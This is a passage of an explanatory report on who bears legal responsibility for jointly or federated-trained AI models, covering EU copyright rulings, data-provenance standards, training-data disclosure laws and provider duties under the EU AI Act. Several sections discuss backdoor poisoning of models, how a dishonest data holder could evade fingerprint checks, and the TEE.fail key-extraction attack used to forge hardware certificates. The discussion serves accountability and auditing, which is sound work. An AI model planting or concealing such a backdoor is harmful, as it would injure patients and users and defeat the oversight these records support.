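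According to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that the company's articles had been used for it. He added that the data mining exception generally permits training. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the exception applies only if developers have lawful access to the works and do not take them from obvious pirate sites.

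Szpunar was stricter about answers to users. A chatbot that fetches a news article and repeats recognisable parts of its wording may infringe the publisher's right. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. This resembles a duty of care more than a rule about copying, and a developer could not meet it by blaming whoever had compiled the data.

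*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) will settle little about training outside the EU, even if the judges follow it. Szpunar discusses whether EU copyright law can reach such training, but he treats the question as hypothetical in this case and warns that some of his views on hypothetical points are provisional.

### Where does training take place?

For Stable Diffusion, each stage led to a different place and a different legal question.

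| Stage | Place | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the dataset | Germany | German courts allowed LAION's copying |
| Training | Amazon machines outside the UK | Getty dropped its claim; the English court made no finding |
| Downloading the finished model | Users' computers in the UK | The model was not an infringing copy; Getty appealed |
| Generating pictures | Users' screens in the UK | Limited trade mark infringement |

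The researchers directed the training from Germany, an English company paid for the machines, and the machines were in a third place. Which country's copyright law applies depends mainly on where the copies are made, which here means where the storage and processors are. A developer can choose that location when it rents the machines and can change it between training runs.

Joint training can complicate or simplify the question of which country's law applies to copies of the training data. Every peer that trained Covenant-72B downloaded text to its own machine, so the peers made copies wherever they were, possibly under the laws of a dozen countries. In the federated tumour project, by contrast, the copies of German scans stayed in Germany, so it would be hard to argue that German law did not apply to them.

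Copyright owners have responded by suing where the companies or machines are. Getty began a separate action against Stability in the United States, where the court will apply American fair use law. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports another case in California, in which a car photography company is suing Stability, Runway and the art website DeviantArt. Naming several parties avoids one of Getty's difficulties in London, where the researchers who had released the first versions were not defendants.

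Lawmakers can also attach duties to the sale of a model instead of its training. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that the copyright law of the place where training occurs normally applies, while the EU AI Act covers any model available to users in the EU, and its copyright provisions are meant to reach training abroad. He thinks this combination creates legal uncertainty.

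Getty also had difficulty with evidence, because Stability knew where it had rented machines and Getty did not. A consortium can avoid a dispute over location by recording where each training run takes place and where every copy of the data is stored. A developer with something to hide has no reason to keep such a record unless the law or a contract requires it.

### Copyright is a poor guide to liability for harm

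These rulings are about intellectual property, so they are of limited use to a patient with an untreated stroke, even though they are among the few in which courts have examined how several parties built one model. LAION won in Hamburg because its copying served research, and the judges had no reason to ask whether it should have screened the pictures for illegal material. A developer could have a licence for every scan it uses and still release a dangerous model. Szpunar remarks that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's implications.

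Which country's law applies also depends on the type of claim. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit, copyright claims fall under the law of the country for which the owner seeks protection. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) reports that the hearing in *Like Company* dealt partly with how this rule applies to training. For most other wrongs, the starting point is the law of the country where the damage occurs. If a model trained in the United States injures a patient in Spain, Spanish law will usually govern the claim.

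The patient would still have trouble proving the claim. Getty could not show which country the training had happened in, even though it was a large company, its opponent admitted using its pictures, and the court held frequent hearings in the six months before the trial. A patient would have to show that something went wrong during the training, and perhaps which party caused it.

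## Provenance standards: who documents data that nobody else can see

A patient who has to prove that something went wrong during training needs records of the training data that were written before the failure. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed it and on what terms others may use it. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners, including agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, issued guidance on AI data security. It recommends tracking provenance, signing data digitally and checking that nobody has altered it, but it is voluntary. In a joint project, only the data holder can write most of the record, and usually nobody else can check it against the data.

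### What a useful record contains

Suppose that hospital A in the stroke project, the Spanish one, had kept this record of its 100 scans.

| Item | Hospital A's entry | Use after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Hospital A, research data office; signed by its head on 14 March 2025 | Identifies who vouched for the record |
| Source | Two scanners in the emergency department, 2021 to 2024 | A mark in the corner might come from one scanner |
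| Licence | Training and testing the stroke model only; no copies outside the hospital | Shows whether the project exceeded its permission |
| Consent | Ethics board approval; 102 patients agreed to stroke research and two later withdrew | Shows whose scans the hospital could use |
| Changes | 10 February: a program removed names and faces. 3 March: a contractor labelled the scans. 12 March: the hospital deleted two patients' scans | Shows who could have altered the labels |
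| Exact version | Version 1.1, with a fingerprint of each scan and its label | Shows whether today's files are the recorded ones |
| Use | Rounds 1 to 40, 17 March to 2 April 2025 | Connects the data with versions of the model |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a code that a standard formula such as SHA-256 calculates from a file. With SHA-256, anyone who repeats the calculation on an identical file gets the same 64 characters, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different result. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Unlike PhotoDNA's fingerprints, which can match a slightly altered picture, these hashes match only exact copies. A version number alone is less reliable, because somebody can change a file and forget to update the number.

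An investigator who found marked scans labelled as healthy would first recalculate the files' fingerprints. If they matched those recorded in March 2025, nobody had changed the files since then, and the investigator would probably examine the contractor's work next. If they didn't match, the hospital would have to explain why the files had changed.

### Datasheets, Croissant and other formats

The best-known format is the datasheet for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and others proposed in 2018. The dataset's creator answers questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. The answers are in prose, so a person can learn a lot from them but software can't easily check them. It is hard to measure how many creators write datasheets. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit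 and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, a similar document for models.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wanted standards that businesses could use when buying and selling data. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* lists the eight it first proposed, which cover source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage (the earlier datasets the data came from). The standards body OASIS took over version 1.0.0 in 2025, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. OASIS published a draft of its own version on 7 May 2026 and invited comments until 12 June, according to its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). There is little evidence that the standards are being used. OASIS reports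 that Hugging Face's model cards include the Alliance's fields, and IBM has published a case study of its own use. The OASIS committee responsible for the standards had only eight voting members in April 2026.

Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, has spread much further. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, many of them on Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML. However, MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines version 1.1, notes that a website can generate the description from whatever documentation it already has. The count is therefore only weak evidence that anyone traced where the data came from.

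Croissant's required fields include the creator, licence, publication date and files. Version numbers, fingerprints and the history of changes are only recommended. Creators can attach standard consent codes, such as "non-commercial use only", so that software can reject forbidden uses automatically. Mistakes are easy to make, and the specification itself contains some. Its opening example gives SHA-256 fingerprints with 32 characters instead of 64. Another example is supposed to permit general research, but its code permits health and biomedical use. Such errors can go unnoticed until a person or program uses the field.

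SPDX and CycloneDX are formats from software security that suppliers use to list the components of a product. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added fields for datasets, including how the data was collected and prepared, its known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. CycloneDX has covered datasets since version 1.5 in 2023 and can name a dataset's owner and custodian. Both can include fingerprints. They would suit the American firm that sells the stroke model, because a hospital that buys it may already require such a list for other software. Many companies produce these lists, but that doesn't show how many fill in the dataset fields.

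For the hospitals, Croissant is probably the most practical choice. The description is separate from the data, so the hospitals can send it to the university while the scans stay where they are. The consortium agreement would have to require the optional fields.

### Wrong licences on public datasets

People often omit or misstate even simple facts about a dataset, such as its licence. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 public text datasets in 2023. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported that popular hosting websites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. The auditors found many of the missing licences by tracing datasets back to their original authors. On Hugging Face, the listed licence was often more permissive than the one the author had chosen.

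These datasets were public, so anyone could have checked them. A hospital has lawyers and an ethics board, so it may make fewer mistakes with consent forms than a volunteer makes when choosing a licence from a menu. But outsiders can't see the hospital's data, so they won't find the mistakes it does make. If a website generates a Croissant description from a page that lists the wrong licence, the description will also repeat the error and make it look more official.

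### The EU's public summary of training content

Two laws require part of this documentation. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission published the compulsory template on 24 July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name all large public datasets, the crawlers that collected web pages and the period of collection. It must also list the top 10% of the web domains used, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. Slaughter and May point out that licensed data requires less detail. The template has a section on removing illegal content but requires no fingerprints, since its main purpose is to help copyright owners and others exercise their rights.

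The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Blankvoort and colleagues built a test of 242 items to grade the summaries. In January 2026 they could find only five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, though its document was not labelled as the legal summary. Where the template required Microsoft to state whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

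More summaries appeared once fines became possible. The researchers' institute found 39 in early August. A later count, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Of the 64 summaries it graded, only 15 received a B or better for transparency. All the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes most providers for naming Common Crawl without specifying which of its dated collections they used, and all of them for not listing the websites they crawled. Without the date, an author can't tell whether a particular page was in the training data.

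These grades reflect the researchers' own reading of the law. In the January study, one person scored each summary and a second checked the scores, so the two did not grade independently. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed pictures, received an A for usefulness even though its summary gave little detail, because the template requires little about licensed data. The graders had no access to the training data, so they could not tell whether a clear and complete answer was true.

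The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Many of them concerned copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### California's AB 2013

California's law came into force on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content. According to Mondaq, the details developers must post on their websites include the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points, whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer first used the data. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022 and also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system.

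California's AB 2013 requires developers to give only a "high-level" summary of their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define this term or provide a compliance mechanism. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions in their first disclosures, without details of specific datasets.

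The table compares the voluntary formats with the two legal duties.

| Instrument | Who fills it in | Main contents | Fingerprint of the data | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset's creator | Purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses | No | Proposed in 2018 |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Data supplier | Source, rights, privacy, method, lineage | Not among the eight standards | 1.0.0; OASIS draft of May 2026 |
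| Croissant | Creator or hosting website | Creator, licence, files; optional history and consent | Recommended | 1.1, January 2026 |
| SPDX | Software supplier | Collection, preparation, bias, sensitive data | Optional | Dataset fields since 3.0 |
| CycloneDX | Software supplier | Contents, sensitive data, owner, custodian | Optional | Dataset fields since 1.5 |
| EU public summary | Model's provider | Types and sources of data, web domains, illegal content | No | Template of July 2025 |
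| AB 2013 | Generative AI developer | Sources, owners, amount, personal and protected data | No | In force January 2026 |

Neither legal duty would help the patient in the stroke case, because the model is not general-purpose and generates no content. Both could apply to a language model trained on text from twenty data holders. The developer would then have to publish facts about text it might never have seen, and it could get them only from the holders. Perkins Coie warns that compliance with AB 2013 may be slow and difficult if a developer did not keep or document its training data. In federated learning, the developer never had the data. The Commission's guidance lets providers explain gaps they cannot fill, but only for models released before 2 August 2025. A developer that plans a joint project now should therefore collect the holders' records before training starts.

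Even a full summary would not let outsiders check the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that validating the quality of training data often requires more access than any existing policy provides.

### IBM's framework for accountable federated learning

In *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (2022), Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues at IBM and the German institute fortiss designed a record for cases where the coordinator cannot see the data. They started from FactSheets, an earlier IBM proposal that suppliers of AI services should publish a standard description of how they built and tested those services. In federated learning, no single supplier knows all the facts, so each party records what it knows.

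1. The project owner specifies the model, the rule for combining updates, the data format and the number of rounds. The aggregator and every data holder record which specification they loaded.
2. Each holder records a fingerprint of its data and a description of where the data came from. It prepares the data for training, then records a new fingerprint and the method it used.
3. In every round, the aggregator records the model it sent to each holder, and each holder records the model it received. The holder also records its settings, its data's fingerprint and the update it sent. The aggregator records the updates it received and used.
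4. Software compares all these claims with one another and with the owner's rules, and an auditor receives the results as a FactSheet.

Each party signs its claims with a private cryptographic key and stores them in a ledger designed to reveal any later changes. A hospital can't plausibly deny making a claim that carries its signature, unless somebody stole its key.

Baracaldo and colleagues built a prototype for German cities that wanted to sort citizens' suggestions by topic without pooling the texts. One sample log describes a project with five parties and ten rounds, in which one party had 703 training texts. The researchers report no test with a dishonest participant.

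The framework is strong where two parties record the same event. If the aggregator leaves out hospital B's update, B's record of sending it will not match the aggregator's list. Comparing records could also expose an aggregator that sends different versions of the model to different hospitals. This gives the hospitals some protection against the university, whereas most of the defences in earlier sections protect the university from the hospitals.

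The aggregator has to record every individual update, but secure aggregation prevents this. It could instead record fingerprints of the masked updates, which would prove which messages arrived but reveal nothing about their contents. Baracaldo and colleagues leave this conflict between privacy and transparency to future research.

### What a signed claim proves

Only hospital A can observe what happens to its scans, so nobody else's record can contradict its account. Its signature proves that it made a claim on a certain date, but not that the claim is true. Poisoned scans have fingerprints as valid as those of clean scans, and a dishonest hospital could record the fingerprint of a clean file and then train on a different one.

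Baracaldo and colleagues are too optimistic about using logged information to find errors. In their example, one hospital's table begins with patients' ages and another's begins with their weights, and they write that the logged information makes it simple to determine whether there is an error. That is true if both hospitals describe their tables correctly, but a hospital that doesn't know its columns are in the wrong order will probably describe them incorrectly.

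A signed claim is still useful because it commits the hospital to one account before anyone knows what will go wrong. If the hospital later produces a cleaned-up dataset, its fingerprint will not match the one in the signed record. If the hospital signed a statement that two radiologists had checked every label when only one had, the consortium can hold it to that statement without first proving that the labels caused the backdoor. A holder that passed on poisoned data in good faith has not signed anything false, and its record may help to trace the supplier.

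An auditor with access to the hospital can repeat a training round using the recorded model, settings and data. If the result differs greatly from the update the hospital sent, the hospital probably trained on something else. Small differences prove little, because the same training program can give slightly different results on different processors. This check works only if the hospital has kept the scans, which may conflict with its duty to delete them.

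### Sealed hardware and visits to the hospital

Sealed hardware at the hospital could verify that the hospital used the data it declared, by certifying that an agreed program produced a particular update from data with a particular fingerprint. Baracaldo and colleagues mention this option and suggest using it for future automated audits.

The certificate would not show that a scan labelled as healthy came from a healthy patient. It would also depend on hardware held by the party under suspicion. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracted secret keys from the sealed areas of Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. An attacker can use stolen keys to forge certificates, but needs physical access to the machine to steal them this way. Sealed hardware therefore still offers reasonable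 protection against remote malware, but less against a hospital determined to forge a certificate.

Somebody has to look at the scans to find out whether the labels are right. An independent specialist could visit each hospital, check the files against the recorded fingerprints and read a random sample. Suppose five scans at a hospital have wrong labels and the specialist reads 30. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 84% at hospital A, which has 100 scans, but only 23% at hospital C, which has 600. The specialist would have to read about 270 scans at C to raise the chance to 95%. That is expensive but possible, unlike reading 355,000 documents from one holder of a text corpus.

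The specialist must also recognise the fault, which is easier when a label is obviously wrong than when the case is doubtful. Patient data law applies to the visit as well. An auditor whom the hospital chooses and pays may be reluctant to report problems, so the consortium should choose the auditor and share the cost.

An audit covers only the files that exist on the day of the visit, so the hospital could replace them afterwards. The fingerprints are most useful for detecting this. If the auditor signs the fingerprints of the files it has checked, the coordinator can require the same ones in every later round, and sealed hardware can supply evidence that the hospital trained on those files. Any change to the data would then need a new check, which may be a nuisance for a hospital that adds patients every week. Checking a small site takes little work. Site 48 in the tumour project had 46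 patients, so one specialist could have checked every outline there before training began.

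## The EU AI Act: which member of a consortium is the provider

A consortium that wants an independent specialist to check its labels must decide who will arrange the visit and act on the result. For models that reach the European market, the EU AI Act gives that job mainly to the provider. A provider develops a model or an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Importers, distributors and organisations that use AI systems in their work have lighter duties.

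Two sets of provider duties matter for joint training. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and programs that sort job applications, must manage risks and meet standards for their training data.

Under the GDPR, three hospitals and a university can be joint controllers and divide the work among themselves, but the AI Act has no such arrangement. *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (Woisetschläger, Mertel et al., 2024) points out that the GDPR assigns roles for each stage of processing, while the AI Act is designed for one central provider responsible for the whole system.

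### The case for the server operator

Woisetschläger and colleagues argue for interpreting "provider" in light of the Act's purpose and confining it to the operator of the central server (the aggregator). Taken literally, the definition could also fit the data holders, since each trains the model and so helps to develop it. But the Act is mainly concerned with the secure design of a system as a whole, which fits the server operator better than a hospital that trains on its own scans.

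There is hardly an alternative with phones, because a phone's owner has few examples, takes part briefly and could not run a compliance programme. But Woisetschläger and colleagues think that hospitals, which already keep careful medical records, could take on part of the work.

They worry that the server operator would be responsible for data it cannot inspect. The operator can choose who takes part in a round and tell the data holders how to prepare their data, but it can't see whether they do so. They suggest technical checks and standard terms that oblige every data holder to report what the provider needs, but concede that reliable protection against tampering with the data does not exist yet. Even with standard terms, the regulator would still pursue the provider if a hospital broke them, and the provider would have to recover its losses from the hospital under the contract.

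They also warn that strict instructions could make the server operator the controller under the GDPR and the data holders only processors. This seems unlikely for hospitals, because they would normally remain joint controllers of a study they chose to join.

A bigger difficulty is that the server operator may not be the party whose name is on the product. In the stroke project, the university runs the server, but the American firm designed and sells the model. The Act's definition of a provider seems to fit the firm, which knows even less about the scans than the university does.

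### What the Commission says about consortia

Paragraph 51 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers a consortium that has several people or organisations develop a general-purpose model for it and then places the model on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be, and the Commission will decide case by case.

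The Commission does not explain which facts would decide who the provider is. Given the definition, the most important are probably whose name is on the model and who decided to release it. Members should settle both points before training begins, because a consortium with no money of its own could not pay a fine, and the Commission might then look for a member that could.

In other examples in the guidelines, a website that hosts a model for its developer is not the provider, while a company that pays another to build a model becomes the provider if it places the model on the market itself. These examples suggest that Stability would be the provider of the Stable Diffusion versions it released, but not necessarily of those the university group put on its own pages. They also support treating Covenant AI as the provider of Covenant-72B, and the anonymous peers would have no provider duties.

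The guidelines have three limits. They cover only general-purpose models, so they don't settle the stroke case. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also don't apply to compensation law, which has its own rules about who pays.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a single provider of a very capable model should divide the oversight and management of risk among its own people. A consortium can borrow the idea of naming one owner for each risk, but it will have to work out for itself how to apply it across several organisations.

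### Models that reach Europe through another company

A developer outside the EU can still be a provider. For example, an American developer might supply a general-purpose model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in France. According to the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the chatbot does, and the American developer is the model's provider.

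The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of the model in the EU, including as part of someone else's system. If the Canadian company then sells the chatbot in France anyway, it becomes the provider of the model. It would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, from data holders it had no contract with. A company that buys a jointly trained model should therefore check for such an exclusion and obtain the training records before selling in the EU.

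### Two thresholds for computing power

The Commission uses training computation as a rough measure of what a model can do. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that create systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society.

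The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives the computation $C$ as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Covenant-72B comes to 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²), or about 4.8 × 10²³. The table applies the same estimate to the other two open training runs.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²³ | Above 10²⁵ |
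|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | No | No |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | No | No |

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which is too small to change any of these answers. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. A model of the same size would have to be trained on about 23 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

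Pluralis-8B is a less certain case than the table suggests. The 10²³ figure is only an indicator, and a model below it is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A recital, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data can do so, and Pluralis-8B fits that description. The Commission revised the figure after a consultation because the smaller models among its original examples came from non-commercial research groups. That reason doesn't apply well to Pluralis, which is a company. Still, the Commission would have to depart from its own indicator to treat Pluralis-8B as general-purpose, and it would probably first do that with a more capable model.

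Dividing the training among several parties does not lower the total computation. If a developer merges separately trained models, the Commission counts the computation used to train all of them. Ten companies that each used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train one part of a model would together reach 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold, although each used only a fifth of it. A provider must estimate the total before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵. The coordinator of a joint project therefore needs computation figures from every contributor.

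Covenant AI has far fewer duties because its model is below this threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The last duty would be very hard to fulfil in an open run, where the infrastructure consists of strangers' computers and every peer holds a full copy of the model. Below 10²⁵ FLOP, these duties apply only if the model matches the most advanced ones or the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. Covenant AI therefore probably did not breach the Act by reporting no tests for dangerous capabilities.

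### When a later developer becomes the provider

When a company trains an existing model further, the Commission treats that company as the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses whether the further training took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For Covenant-72B, a third of the original training computation is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 367 billion tokens of further training. Covenant AI's own fine-tuning used 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the original computation. Another company could do the same amount of fine-tuning without becoming a provider. If a company doesn't know the original computation and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and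 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

This indicator is a poor guide to poisoning. Training Covenant-72B on the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document experiment would take less than a millionth of its original computation. Training it on a hundred times as many poisoned documents would still take far less than a third. The Commission could argue that a backdoor had significantly changed the model's risk, but the published indicator would not support that argument. The person who planted the backdoor might still face criminal charges or a claim for damages.

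A modifier that passes the threshold takes on duties only for its own changes. It must document the further training and summarise the data it added, while the original provider remains responsible for the original data.

High-risk systems have another rule, which contains no computing threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, another party becomes the provider in any of three situations:

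- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A hospital that bought the stroke model and retrained it on its own scans might become the provider of the retrained version. The American firm would no longer be that version's provider, but it would have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known faults and give the hospital access for testing. A developer whose system was not high-risk does not have these duties if someone else turns it into a high-risk system after the developer clearly ruled out that use.

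### What an open-source release escapes

Providers of general-purpose models have fewer duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model has systemic risk.

| Duty | Applies to an open-source release? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including the training process and test results | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
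| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes |

The Commission reasons that an open release already reveals a good deal about a model but little about its data. This reasoning is sensible for copyright but less helpful to someone investigating a backdoor, because the missing technical documentation would have described how the parties trained and tested the model. A jointly trained model that is released openly can therefore lawfully come with less documentation than one that a single company sells.

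A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The parameters must be public, along with information about the model's design and use. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require large companies to pay. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate, but a general ban on use in the EU would probably disqualify a licence.

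The provider also must not make money from access to the model. Under the guidelines, a provider fails this test if people can reach the model only on a website that charges them or shows them paid advertisements. It generally also fails if users must provide personal data to get access. Optional paid support is allowed as long as the model remains freely available without it.

The tokens that peers earned for helping to train Covenant-72B should not by themselves disqualify Covenant AI from the exemption, even if the company hoped to profit from a rise in the tokens' price. All the examples of monetisation in the guidelines involve some cost or condition for users, and nobody had to pay to download the model. The answer would change if users had to buy or spend tokens to run it.

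Pluralis wants to build models whose parameters are hidden and whose users pay the contributors. Such a model would fail both the publication test and the payment test, so whoever counted as its provider would have to produce full documentation.

### Training data that the provider cannot inspect

Article 10 of the Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must manage how people collect, label and clean the data, and must also check it for bias and gaps.

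These requirements are demanding for a firm that never sees a scan, but they don't make it responsible for every mistake. Woisetschläger and colleagues note that Article 10 allows for "appropriate measures". If hospital A mislabelled five scans despite a sound procedure, the firm could show that it had required two radiologists to check every label and had asked for evidence that they did. If it had never asked how the hospitals label their scans, it would have little defence. The records described in the previous section, such as fingerprints and an independent specialist's report, are the obvious evidence to collect.

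Checking for bias may require information about health or ethnic origin, which the GDPR specially protects. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, moved the exception that permits such checks into a new Article 4a and extended it. Providers and deployers may use sensitive data for these checks when nothing else would work, but they may not pass it to other parties. The exception is therefore of little use to a firm that would have to obtain the scans from the hospitals. It would be better for each hospital to run the check on its own computers and report the result, although a hospital that neither provides nor uses the finished system can't rely on Article 4a and would need another legal basis.

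### What suppliers owe the provider

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help that the supplier must give so that the provider can comply with the Act.

Data is not on this list. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, nevertheless includes data suppliers. In federated learning, a hospital might instead fall under the rule because it sends back its own trained version of the model, and the 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list. No court has tested this interpretation.

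To support compliance with Article 10, Schnurr proposes that data suppliers describe the following:

- the type and general content of the data
- any checks or improvements to its quality, and any correction for bias
- how they manage the data at each stage
- where available, measures of quality, records of what the dataset contains, known gaps and the results of tests for bias

A supplier that has trained a model should give this information separately for the training, validation and test data. A hospital could provide nearly all of it without releasing any scans.

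It is less clear whom the hospital has to tell. In the stroke project, its contract is with the university, and the firm may have no contract with any hospital. Schnurr thinks Article 25(4) should bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The university would then have to give the firm the information and collect it from the hospitals under its own agreements with them. This is practical, since a provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it has never heard of. But if the consortium agreement lacks a necessary clause, the firm could have no way to get the information. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act contains little about suppliers further up the chain and asks for guidance.

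Schnurr would let providers ask suppliers only for information needed for a specific duty, with broader requests allowed where the supplier's contribution has more influence on the system's risks. The firm could therefore ask much more of the hospitals than of the cloud company. If details are too sensitive to give to the provider, an independent third party could check them. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series containing the paper. Large technology companies often supply such components, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the argument about unknown suppliers is strong regardless of their involvement.

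The amendment also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 25(4). It refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, representatives, importers and distributors. A hospital that only contributes to training is none of these, so the fine may apply to the firm that failed to secure an agreement but not to the hospital that refused to sign one.

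Article 25(4) exempts people who publish tools or components under an open-source licence, but not developers of general-purpose models. A group such as LAION, which gives its dataset to everyone, would probably have no duty under it to help a company that used the dataset. Covenant AI might have to help a company that built a high-risk system on its model, even though the general-purpose rules don't require it to give such companies documentation for an open-source release. Schnurr reads the article as requiring this help only if the two had a contract.

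The Commission has promised to clarify some of this in guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, both listed as forthcoming in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. There was no sign of the value-chain guidelines by early December 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that these deal only with which systems are high-risk. For now, consortia have to write their agreements without official advice on what a data holder must supply.

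### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the regulation did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
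| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The Commission can therefore already act against the provider of a jointly trained language model. It can demand information, test the model, require the provider to reduce risks and have the model recalled from the market. A recall would have little effect on the copies of Covenant-72B that people already have.

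Articles 10 and 25 would apply later to medical projects. Software that detects strokes would normally be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so the articles would not apply to it until August 2028. They may never apply in full, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, including the requirements in Articles 10 and 25.

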